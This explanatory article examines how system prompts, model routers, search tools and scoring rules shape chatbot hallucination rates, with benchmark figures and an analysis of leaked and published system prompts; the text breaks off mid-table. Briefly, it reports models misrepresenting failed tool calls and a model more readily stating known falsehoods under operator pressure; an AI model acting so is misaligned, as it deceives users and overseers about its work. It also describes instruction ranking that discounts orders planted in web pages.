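# How system prompts, tools and orchestration change the factual reliability of deployed language models

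## The parts of a deployed chatbot and how its errors are counted

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model and the software built around it. The model is a program that has learned to continue whatever text it receives by training on a very large body of text. On its own it cannot open a web page or look at a calendar. It receives its input as one long text, the context, which holds instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or search results. A second program, the harness, assembles the context, runs the searches that the model requests and delivers the finished answer. The operator is the company or developer that builds the product and sets its instructions and tools. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and operates the product. Other operators pay to use a model through an API, a programming interface that lets developers call the model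 directly.

Chatbots sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact. Researchers call these statements hallucinations and usually report them as a property of the model. This is only partly right, because the instructions, the choice of model, the searches and the pages they return all affect whether an answer is true. The same model can therefore be right in one product and wrong in another. A tester can also report a hallucination rate of 27% or 50% from the same set of answers, depending on what they divide the number of wrong answers by.

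### One question from the screen to the answer

Suppose a user types "Who is the current head of company X?", and suppose the company replaced its chief executive in March 2026.

Before the model receives the question, the harness puts a system prompt in front of it, which is standing text from the operator that the user normally does not see. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* says that every conversation in the Claude apps starts with one, and that Anthropic's changes to these prompts do not reach developers who use the API. The system prompt can supply today's date, without which "current" has no fixed meaning. It can also state facts, and an outdated line about company X would go straight into the answer. Finally, it can set a policy for questions of this kind. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that reproduces the English prompt,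 includes an instruction for questions about current officeholders to give the model's latest information, note that it may be outdated and point the user to web search. The user then gets a warning with the old name, which might otherwise appear alone.

The next part of the context is the conversation, where an earlier turn may already contain the wrong name, from the user or from a previous answer. Claude users can switch models in the middle of a chat, so a previous answer may come from a model with older knowledge. The conversation can also contain text that neither the user nor the model wrote. Anthropic's harness can append reminders to a user's message in a long conversation, and developers using Anthropic's API can insert system messages partway through, including ones that apply to a single turn. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document of test results that the company published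 with the model, describes training models to resolve conflicting instructions by following system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages. If a developer has told a model trained this way to answer only from an outdated company handbook, it should do so even when a user asks it to look further.

The harness may then have to choose a model, which it does with a component called a router. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picked between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions took over. Anthropic redirects some queries from its Claude Fable 5 model to Opus 5 as a safety measure, on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. A question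 about a chief executive would seldom trigger this. A redirected query goes to a less capable model with more recent knowledge. Opus 5 has reliable knowledge up to the end of May 2026, while Fable 5's extends to January 2026, according to Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5*.

The chosen model can answer closed-book, meaning from its training alone, without search or documents. Its accuracy then depends heavily on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training no longer covers events reliably. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, its cutoff was already more than four months past. If asked that day who ran company X, it would most likely have named the previous chief executive. Products also offer models with different cutoffs side by side. In the spring of 2026, an earlier version of Anthropic's *System Prompts* documentation listed a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude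 Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If company X had changed its chief executive in October 2025, the answer could have depended on which of these models the user had picked.

If the harness offers a search tool, the model can instead write a tool call, a structured request such as a search query, which the harness carries out. The model may make no call because it already has a name to offer, or it may search for the wrong thing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point to both problems in *AA-Omniscience*: models with a poor sense of what they know skip tools they need, and models with little background knowledge search badly because they do not recognise an acronym or its context. The harness and the prompt also affect how the model searches. Orchestration, the part of the harness that determines which model calls, tool calls and checks happen and in what order, may allow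 one search or twenty. Anthropic's prompt instructs Opus 4.7 to search again when the first results are off target.

The harness then places the result in the context. Finding outside text and giving it to the model is called retrieval. The page may date from 2024 or be about another company with a similar name. There may also be no page. OpenAI tested this case by disabling browsing tools or making them return error codes, then checking the model's responses. Its 2025 reasoning model o3 misrepresented what had happened in 61% of cases, and the GPT-5 reasoning model did in 11%.

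Last, the model writes the final text and the harness delivers it. Even with the right page in the context, the model can copy the wrong name or turn "interim" into "current". Reading a text correctly is a separate skill from remembering or searching, as benchmark scores show. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models on answering from a supplied document, on closed-book questions, on questions that need search, and on images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on documents, at 74.2%, and thirteenth on search, at 63.9%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% closed-book and 73.2% with search, but the two tests use different questions, so the gap does not measure what search adds to a given answer.

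### Three causes of a false answer

Each of these faults leads to a false answer in one of three ways: the model lacks the fact, it has the fact but does not produce it, or it received a wrong or outdated text and passed it on. A missing fact calls for more training data or a search tool, a failed recall for more thinking time, and a bad text for better sources.

When a model gives a wrong answer, the user can't tell whether it never stored the fact or failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these cases without access to a model's internals. They extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions for each. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original article up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question in that context. The fact counted as stored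 if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were right. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. In one of their examples, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band played its first concert there. A fact counted as known only if more than half of the gradable responses to each of the four questions were right.

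By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

These numbers support only limited conclusions. A fact counts as "known" only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly, so a user who asks the easy version will see fewer failures than 25–33% suggests. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change over time. Near-complete storage of settled encyclopedia facts is therefore little evidence that a model has stored who runs company X today. If that person was appointed after the model's training, only new text in the context can supply the fact, and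 longer reasoning will at best produce a good guess.

Adding text to the context introduces the third cause of error, a bad source. If the search returns an outdated page from 2024 and the model repeats it accurately, the answer is false, but a checker who compares the answer with the page will find nothing wrong. An answer can also be true even though the supplied documents don't support it. Tests of document-based answering, such as the one in FACTS, measure whether the documents support the answer, while closed-book tests measure whether the answer is true. Closed-book tests can't detect errors caused by a bad source because they supply no sources. A wrong answer can also have more than one cause. For example, the model may not know the new name, search for it and find the old one. To tell what happened, an investigator needs the whole context, not only the answer.

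### Accuracy, abstention and three hallucination rates

A model that lacks a fact can avoid giving a false answer by abstaining, either by declining to answer or by responding "I don't know". Any count of errors therefore has to distinguish at least correct answers, false answers and abstentions, as two widely used closed-book tests do.

SimpleQA is the older of the two. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that two people agreed on independently. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models got it wrong, so the test is harder than ordinary use. They also required answers that never change, which rules out our question about company X. A grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response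 that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect even if the model adds that it is unsure. Wei and colleagues estimate, from a third person's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions, that about 3% of the test items are faulty.

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues filtered them for difficulty. The models get no tools, but they do get a system prompt stating that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so the results describe a model under that instruction and not the bare model. Fewer than 2% of the questions became answerable only in 2025, so the test, like SimpleQA, mostly covers specialised, settled facts and gives little idea of how a product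 handles news.

For the definitions, let *c* be the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *a* the number of abstentions, out of *N* questions. Accuracy is *c/N* and the abstention rate is *a/N*. Three different fractions go by the name of hallucination rate, or something close to it:

- wrong answers over all questions, *i/N*;
- wrong answers over attempted questions, *i/(c + i)*;
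- wrong answers over questions not answered correctly, *i/(i + a)*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the numbers needed to compare different ways of counting errors. On AA-Omniscience, the model answered 46.9% of questions correctly and 26.5% incorrectly, and abstained on 26.6%. Out of every 1,000 questions, it got 265 wrong, which is about 36% of the 734 it attempted and about 50% of the 531 it did not answer correctly. The card also reports that Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, answered 20.9% incorrectly and abstained on 5.7%, which leaves 73.4% correct.

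| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Abstention | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| Wrong, over all questions | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Wrong, over attempted questions | 36.1% | 22.2% |
| Wrong, over questions not answered correctly | 49.9% | 78.6% |

Mythos 5 is better by the first two hallucination rates in the table and much worse by the last. It gives fewer false answers because it answers more questions correctly, but when it lacks the correct answer, it nearly always answers anyway. Dividing false answers by all questions gives the chance that a question from this test produces a false answer. Dividing by attempted questions gives the chance that an answer is false once the model has given one, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe it. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly measures how often the model gives a false answer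 instead of declining, but not how often it lacks the correct answer.

The publishers disagree on which measure to use. Anthropic calls incorrect answers as a share of all questions the most direct measure of factual hallucination. Artificial Analysis, which created the test, uses "hallucination rate" only for incorrect answers as a share of questions not answered correctly. It also grades some answers as partially correct and includes them in the denominator, which becomes *p + i + a*. Anthropic's three-way grading has no partially correct class, so the 50% calculated above may not match a figure that Artificial Analysis publishes for the same model.

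Sometimes the denominator of an error rate isn't stated. The SimpleQA table in OpenAI's GPT-5 card lists the smaller reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, at 22% accuracy and a 26% "hallucination rate". The second figure most naturally reads as a share of all questions, which would mean that the model abstained on 52%. If it is a share of attempted questions, the model gave wrong answers to only about 8% of all questions and abstained on about 70%.

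One could instead combine the results into a single score. Wei and colleagues propose one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and a penalty of *p* points for a wrong answer (*p* here is not the count of partial answers). A model that is right with probability *q* scores *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) points on average by answering, so answering beats abstaining only when *q* exceeds *p*/(1 + *p*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 9, both Claude models in the table would score below zero.

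AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 for its main index and multiplies the average by 100. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth in November 2025 among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The best of them scored 4.8. Anthropic's figures for June 2026 correspond to scores of 20 for Sonnet 5 and 53 for Mythos 5.

A small change in how often a model answers can be mistaken for a change in its knowledge. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its accuracy is therefore higher, but its net score is slightly lower.

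### Errors in long answers, and stated confidence

All of this assumes one question with one short answer. A real reply about company X might run to several paragraphs and cover the new chief executive's career, the date of the appointment and the share price. Testers then measure either the proportion of individual claims that are false or the proportion of answers that contain at least one false claim.

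The share of claims that are false can differ widely from the share of answers that contain an error. If each claim had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that has confused two people will get several details wrong at once, so the same number of false claims affects fewer answers. A reply with one false claim in ten has a claim error rate of 10%, while a longer reply with two in forty has a rate of 5% but twice as many errors. An operator who asks for fuller answers could therefore lower the claim error rate while increasing the share of answers that contain an error.

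OpenAI used both measures for GPT-5, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and with browsing on. The reasoning model's share of claims with a minor or major error was 65% smaller than o3's, and its share of responses with at least one major error was 78% smaller. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, since only the first includes minor errors. The grader was a language model with web access. Human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did.

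Then there is the question of whether a model signals which of its answers to trust. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers a model gives with 75% confidence, three quarters should be correct. The usual summary, which *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test modelled on SimpleQA, also uses, is expected calibration error. The tester sorts *n* answers into *M* groups by stated confidence and computes

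$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

where *n_m* is the number of answers in group *m*, acc*_m* the share of them that are right, and conf*_m* their average stated confidence. Say a model answers 100 questions. It claims 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%, so the gap is 15 points. On the other 40 it claims 60% and gets 22 right, which is 55%, a gap of 5 points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

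A model with a low calibration error can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that gets 30% of its answers right and always claims 30% confidence has an error of zero. The formula also ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *KoSimpleQA* computes the error only on attempted questions, excluding abstentions.

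In practice, models have mostly been overconfident. Wei and colleagues asked 2024 models to give a percentage confidence with each answer and found that the models consistently overstated it. The researchers also put each question to a model 100 times and used the frequency of its most common answer as a measure of confidence. By this measure, OpenAI's o1-preview was roughly calibrated, so how often it repeated an answer indicated how reliable that answer was, but a user who asks only once can't see this.

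Extra reasoning does not reliably fix this. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size on SimpleQA and found that the reasoning models left far fewer questions unanswered, usually without a significant gain in accuracy. The smaller reasoning models were often worse calibrated too, while large ones such as DeepSeek's did clearly better on the questions they answered. A router that sends a question to a small reasoning model may therefore change how often the product declines to answer, and how far users can rely on its tone to judge an answer, even if its accuracy stays the same.

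## What system prompts contain and which facts they supply

An operator who edits a system prompt does not change the model. The model's weights, the numbers that training has set, stay the same. The edit changes the text that the model continues. A model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and calculates the probability of each token from everything before it. If *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's question and *y*₁ to *y_T* the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

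$$P(y \mid s, u) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid s, u, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *θ* stands for the weights. Since *s* appears in every factor, a sentence in the prompt can affect the last word of an answer as much as the first. It can supply a fact that the model never learned, or make a false statement more likely than the true one the model did learn.

### Whose instructions count

Nothing in this formula gives the operator's text more weight than the user's. The ranking of system, developer and user messages comes from training on conversations in which every message carries a label for its source. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) adds one level above these three and one below:

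1. root: rules in the *Model Spec* that no message can override;
2. system: rules and messages that only OpenAI can supply;
3. developer: instructions from whoever builds on the API;
4. user: instructions from the person typing;
5. guideline: defaults, for example on style, that context alone can override.

An outside operator's system prompt counts as a developer message in this scheme. Search results, quoted text and the model's own earlier answers have no authority. The model should gather all the instructions in its context and drop any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, have been replaced by a later message of the same rank, or look like mistakes. If a web page contains an order to praise a product, the model should ignore the order but can still use the page as information.

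The ranking determines which instruction applies, but not whether the statements in a prompt are true. If an operator's prompt contains last year's price, the model usually has nothing to check it against. An operator can also tell the model to say something false. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can override. The company promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but it only encourages API developers to follow the same principle. Models also differ in how readily they comply. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and that, in some situations, it complies more often when an operator's prompt tells it to state something it knows is untrue.

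Models don't follow the ranking perfectly either. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the rules, can't cover every situation and can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason, which may then fail in a new setting. This matters for dates, because OpenAI adds its own to the prompt. Willison (2025) found in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that GPT-5 gave the current date through the API even when his own prompt contained only an instruction to speak French. To test a scheduling agent on a fixed day, the developer who started the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* told several models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 answered 6 February. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, also with high confidence, and its output cited the system message as the reason. OpenAI's date outranks the developer's if the two conflict, but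 a request to pretend need not conflict with the real date, and the two models evidently resolved this differently.

### What 407 prompts contain

Companies rarely publish their system prompts. Anthropic began publishing its own in August 2024 (Willison, *Anthropic Release Notes*, 2024), and volunteers keep collections of other companies' prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) merges four of these collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Only 31 are official, all from Anthropic, and the rest are leaked or reconstructed. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 370.

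A simple program split each prompt into paragraph-like blocks and assigned each block to the category whose vocabulary it matched best. About 58% of the classified words fell into blocks about tools and how to call them, 12% into formatting and style, 7% into memory and context, and 5% into safety policy. The rest covered identity, legal matters and other material. Because the shares are based on word counts, long prompts weigh more than short ones. The shares also don't measure influence, since one sentence about guessing could affect more answers than a thousand words on how to edit a file.

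Patsakis and colleagues also searched for emphatic rules, which they identified by words such as "CRITICAL", "NEVER" or "MUST NOT". They found 4,725, of which 229, or just under 5%, concerned hallucination and accuracy. More concerned tool use (639) and fewer concerned harmful content (56). The count misses rules written without such words, such as Anthropic's instructions on outdated knowledge.

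For five Claude models, the collections held both the prompt that Anthropic had published and a leaked one. The leaked texts averaged 20,215 words, about 6.6 times the published average of 3,080, and most of the additional words concerned tools. In four pairs, the leaked text contained 76–94% of the published text's five-word sequences, which suggests that these leaks are at least partly genuine. In the fifth pair, for Sonnet 4.6, it contained only 38%.

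Anthropic's documentation partly explains the difference. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when search is on. A developer who copies the published prompt into an API call therefore misses instructions that matter a great deal for accuracy, such as when to search and how to cite the results.

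The study's percentages are rough. Nobody has verified the leaked files, and 341 of the 407 have no near-duplicate that could confirm their wording. Patsakis and colleagues checked the classifier on just 48 blocks, using reference labels from a separate keyword-based program. The classifier matched those labels on 35 blocks (73%), including four of six tool blocks and four of six safety blocks. The gap between 58% and 5% is wide enough to remain even if many blocks were misclassified, but the exact figures may be wrong. The study did not run any model, so it can't show whether a prompt with more rules about accuracy produces fewer false answers.

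### Dates, cutoffs and product details

System prompts supply facts as well as instructions. The English prompt reproduced on Anthropic's French-language page *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a placeholder that the harness replaces with the current date and time. It then gives the model's knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026. The prompt tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from today. The model needs both dates to do this, because the gap between them indicates how much may have changed.

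Leaving the date out of a system prompt can make an answer false even when every other fact is right. Suppose a shop's assistant runs on a model with a training cutoff of January 2026, and the operator hasn't supplied the date. On 5 December 2026, a customer pastes in a warranty that expired on 30 September and asks whether it still applies. If the model assumes it is the end of February 2026, it will reply that the warranty has seven months left. It has read the document and done the subtraction correctly, and nothing in the context would prompt it to add a warning.

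A supplied date can also be wrong. In *Assist can't get the date right*, a forum thread about the home-automation software Home Assistant, a user reports asking for tomorrow's weather at 10:30 on a Tuesday evening and getting Thursday's forecast. The user suspects that the model received the time in UTC, the international reference time, by which an evening in America is already the next day. The assistant gave the right date when asked for it directly, so an operator who tested it only that way would have missed the fault. A date typed into the prompt by hand is wrong from the next day on. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes a model's audit of the writer's own standing instructions, which found a fixed date that gave every session the wrong day, along with figures that were two months old.

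Operators can save money by keeping the time in a prompt vague. Through caching, a provider stores its processing of the start of a context and reuses it as long as that text stays identical, which saves computation. A time that changes every second prevents reuse of everything after it. Anthropic puts the date near the end of its prompt, which makes sense for caching, as Willison notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). A developer in the forum thread *Caching rate drop after switching to Responses API* had added the exact time to a prompt, lost the savings and replaced the time with the word "Evening". A model can use that word to choose a greeting, but not to tell a customer whether a shop closes in ten minutes.

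The cutoff date in a system prompt has to match the model. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists dates from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Fable 5. An operator who changes models but keeps the old date will get needless warnings if the new model's knowledge is more recent, and too few if it is older.

Product details in a system prompt become outdated when the company releases something new. In the Fable 5 prompt of 9 June 2026, Anthropic called Fable 5 the most advanced generally available Claude model. By 1 September, that description applied to Fable 5.1. If a product still used Fable 5 with the June prompt in September, a user who asked for Anthropic's best public model would get a confident false answer. The model could not correct the error from its training data, which ends months before either model was released.

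System prompts can also fill gaps in a model's training. The Opus 5 prompt contains a dated notice that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Both events happened after the model's cutoff, and the notice includes an instruction to check for newer information when the model can search. Another instruction is to refer people to a named replacement instead of an eating-disorder helpline that has closed.

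Undated wording ages worse. The Opus 5 prompt's passage on queries redirected from Fable 5 includes the remark that users may be confused because "it's very recent!" The remark appeared in July and was still there on 9 November, five months after Fable 5's launch, although Anthropic had updated the model names in the same passage. The passage also gives the model a quotation from Anthropic's launch post that names Opus 5 as the substitute model. In July 2026, the post itself named Opus 4.8 there. Unless Anthropic has since edited the post, a model that quotes it from the prompt will misquote it.

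Patsakis and colleagues counted details that could go out of date, including dates, web addresses, version numbers and model names. The leaked prompt for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop program for office work, runs to 34,900 words and contains 922 of them. Many are repeats, since the 753 mentions of models cover only 15 different names and the 12 web addresses only six. The study did not check how many of the details were already out of date.

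### Instructions that pull in different directions

A long prompt can also contain incompatible instructions. In the same study, 286 of the 407 files contained instructions to be brief and instructions to be thorough, and 85 contained instructions to ask clarifying questions and instructions not to. OpenAI's rule that a later message replaces an earlier one of the same rank doesn't resolve conflicts within a single prompt.

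Many of these pairs may be harmless. For example, Anthropic's instruction to give a high-level summary unless the user asks for depth mentions both short and long answers without contradicting itself. Patsakis and colleagues also caution that their program detects whether two kinds of wording occur in one file, not whether they contradict each other. A real conflict would matter for accuracy because tests show that asking for brevity can change the error rate.

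### How Anthropic's wording changed during 2026

Anthropic dates its system prompt pages, so readers can compare the wording on accuracy across versions. The Fable 5.1 text comes from Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German-language page with the prompt in English.

| | Fable 5, 9 June | Opus 5, 24 July | Fable 5.1, 1 September | Opus 5, 30 October and 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
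| Stated cutoff | End of January 2026 | End of May 2026 | End of June 2026 | End of May 2026 |
| Current officeholders | Latest known name, a warning and a pointer to web search | Same | Same | Same |
| Details the model can't verify | No specific rule | No specific rule | Flag them, and don't guess without a basis | No general rule, but no children's medicine doses from memory |
| Length of caveats | No specific rule | Brief | Brief | Brief |

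The core instructions on dates and search hardly changed, and the advice on current officeholders is identical in all five versions except for the month. The suggestion to use web search is consistent with a prompt written for chats without search.

The wording on uncertainty changed more. Fable 5.1 must flag any web address, figure, name or other fact that it can't verify, and say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. Opus 5 still lacked this rule in November, though by 30 October it had a narrower one for questions about over-the-counter medicine for children. If search is available, Opus 5 should find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it should give no number and refer the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or a doctor. Switching from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 in the same app therefore also changes the instructions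 about guessing.

The Fable 5.1 prompt also includes the rule, already in the July prompt for Opus 5, that disclaimers and caveats should be brief. This rule conflicts slightly with the new requirement to flag each unverified detail, since an answer with ten uncertain figures would need either ten flags or one general warning.

Anthropic's prompt pages give no reasons for these changes. Breunig (2026) compares leaked prompts in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* and argues that prompts have to adapt as models and products keep changing. The new rule against guessing fits this reading. Fable 5.1 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests, so the company may have added the rule to counter that tendency. It may equally have been responding to user complaints or adopting a rule it would want for any model.

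## How instructions about answering change the error rate

Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1 is that the model should say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for a fact. The rule doesn't specify how sure the model must be before it answers, and the right level depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an invented meaning for an acronym with a false capacity limit for a lift. An operator can state the required confidence in the prompt as a number, or just give the model permission to say "I don't know". Operators also ask for short answers, give the model an expert's role, demand accuracy, or name the sources and views it should trust. Some of these instructions greatly change the number of false answers, while others barely affect it.

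### When answering pays

In an earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the same four researchers proposed telling the model how its answers will score. The prompt sets a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *q* is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

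$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q(1-t) - (1-q)\,t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when *q* exceeds *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for 0.75, which would move the break-even point to two thirds.) Wei and colleagues proposed the same penalty for SimpleQA, but here the operator chooses the confidence required to answer, and that determines the penalty.

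At a threshold of 0, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so guessing instead of abstaining can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the 2025 paper grade this way. The researchers argue that developers who choose models by these scores end up with models that guess, which would explain why a model needs an instruction to stop guessing.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 50 of them, a 60% chance on 30 and a 20% chance on 20. If it answers everything, it gives 2.5 + 12 + 16 = 30.5 false answers on average. If it answers only when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.5, it skips the 20 hardest questions. With a threshold of 0.75, it also skips the 30 middling ones.

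| Rule | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, over attempted questions | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0 | 30.5% | −22 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 65.5 | 14.5 | 20 | 18.1% | 22 |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 5.0% | 40 |

The number of right answers never rises, because the instruction adds no knowledge. It reduces errors by lowering coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, and higher thresholds lose more right answers for each error avoided. Going from no threshold to 0.5 avoids 16 false answers and loses 4 right ones. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 avoids another 12 false answers but loses 18 more right ones. That could be worthwhile for a service that advises on medicine doses but not for a quiz game.

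The calculation also assumes that the model's confidence estimates are accurate. If it assigns 80% confidence to the questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, it will answer them under a threshold of 0.75 and give 14.5 false answers instead of 2.5, even while following the instruction as well as it can.

### What models do with a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on four commercial models from 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In one condition they asked only the question. In others they added either the threshold and the credit for abstaining, or an instruction never to abstain. The table shows the results without any extra checking of the answers. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The wrong and abstained columns were calculated from the published scores, so they could be off by a point because of rounding.

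| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question: right | 71% | 49% | 49% | 37% |
| Bare question: wrong | 28% | 44% | 47% | 30% |
| Bare question: abstained | 1% | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Net score, bare question | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Net score, threshold of 0.5 stated | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Right, when told never to abstain | 71% | 50% | 49% | 46% |

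Stating the threshold raised every model's net score, which means it removed more wrong answers than right ones. The gain was large for GPT-5 and Grok 4, which rarely abstained by default, and small for Gemini 3 Pro.

In the last row, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions when the prompt contained only the question. Adding one line that told it to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly a quarter of the forced guesses were right. This matters when comparing products, because a change in the prompt can reverse an accuracy ranking. OpenAI's o4-mini slightly beats GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA questions given alone, because GPT-5-mini often abstains, but GPT-5-mini does better once the prompt explains the scoring.

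All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid scoring below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

GPT-4o abstained too readily in an experiment that Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice and first measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options. The prompt then told the model to judge its chance of being right, without writing it down, and to answer only if that chance was above a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more often at higher thresholds. But on a question where its measured confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer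 at a threshold of about 46%, when, judging by its measured confidence, it should have kept answering until the threshold reached 80%.

The wording that worked for GPT-4o failed for Google's Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction, keeping the same answer format. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80%. The researchers kept one that produced 100% abstention. It replaces "First rate on a scale" with "Begin by judging" and makes other similarly small changes. Because they chose it for its abstention rate, Gemma's later results depend on a hand-picked prompt. An operator who copies a tested instruction to a new model may have to repeat that search.

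The experiment also suggests why such instructions can work. Kumaran and colleagues found a pattern in Gemma's internal activity that separated confident from unconfident answers, and added or subtracted it while the model ran. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered confidence and on 7.0% when they raised it, so something like confidence affects whether the model answers. But that signal is a poor predictor of whether an answer is correct. As Gemma went from answering about a third of the questions to 93% of them, its accuracy on the ones it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If confidence had picked out the right answers well, accuracy would have been much higher when the model answered few questions.

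Small open models hardly respond to the confidence threshold in their instructions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, average abstention fell from 24% to 19%. A model with stable confidence in its answer has no reason to decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one, but models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst model did it on 40%.

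Moon then told the models how likely their own answer was to be right, so that they didn't have to estimate this, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule perfectly), they averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But on ordinary questions, where they had to supply the probability themselves, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most about three points.

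### Permission to abstain

Wording that mentioned abstaining as an option strongly affected the same small models' responses. Moon asked them 500 trivia questions under several instructions, all but one of which stated a threshold of 0.75.

| Instruction | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule plus a request to reply in a few words | 9% |
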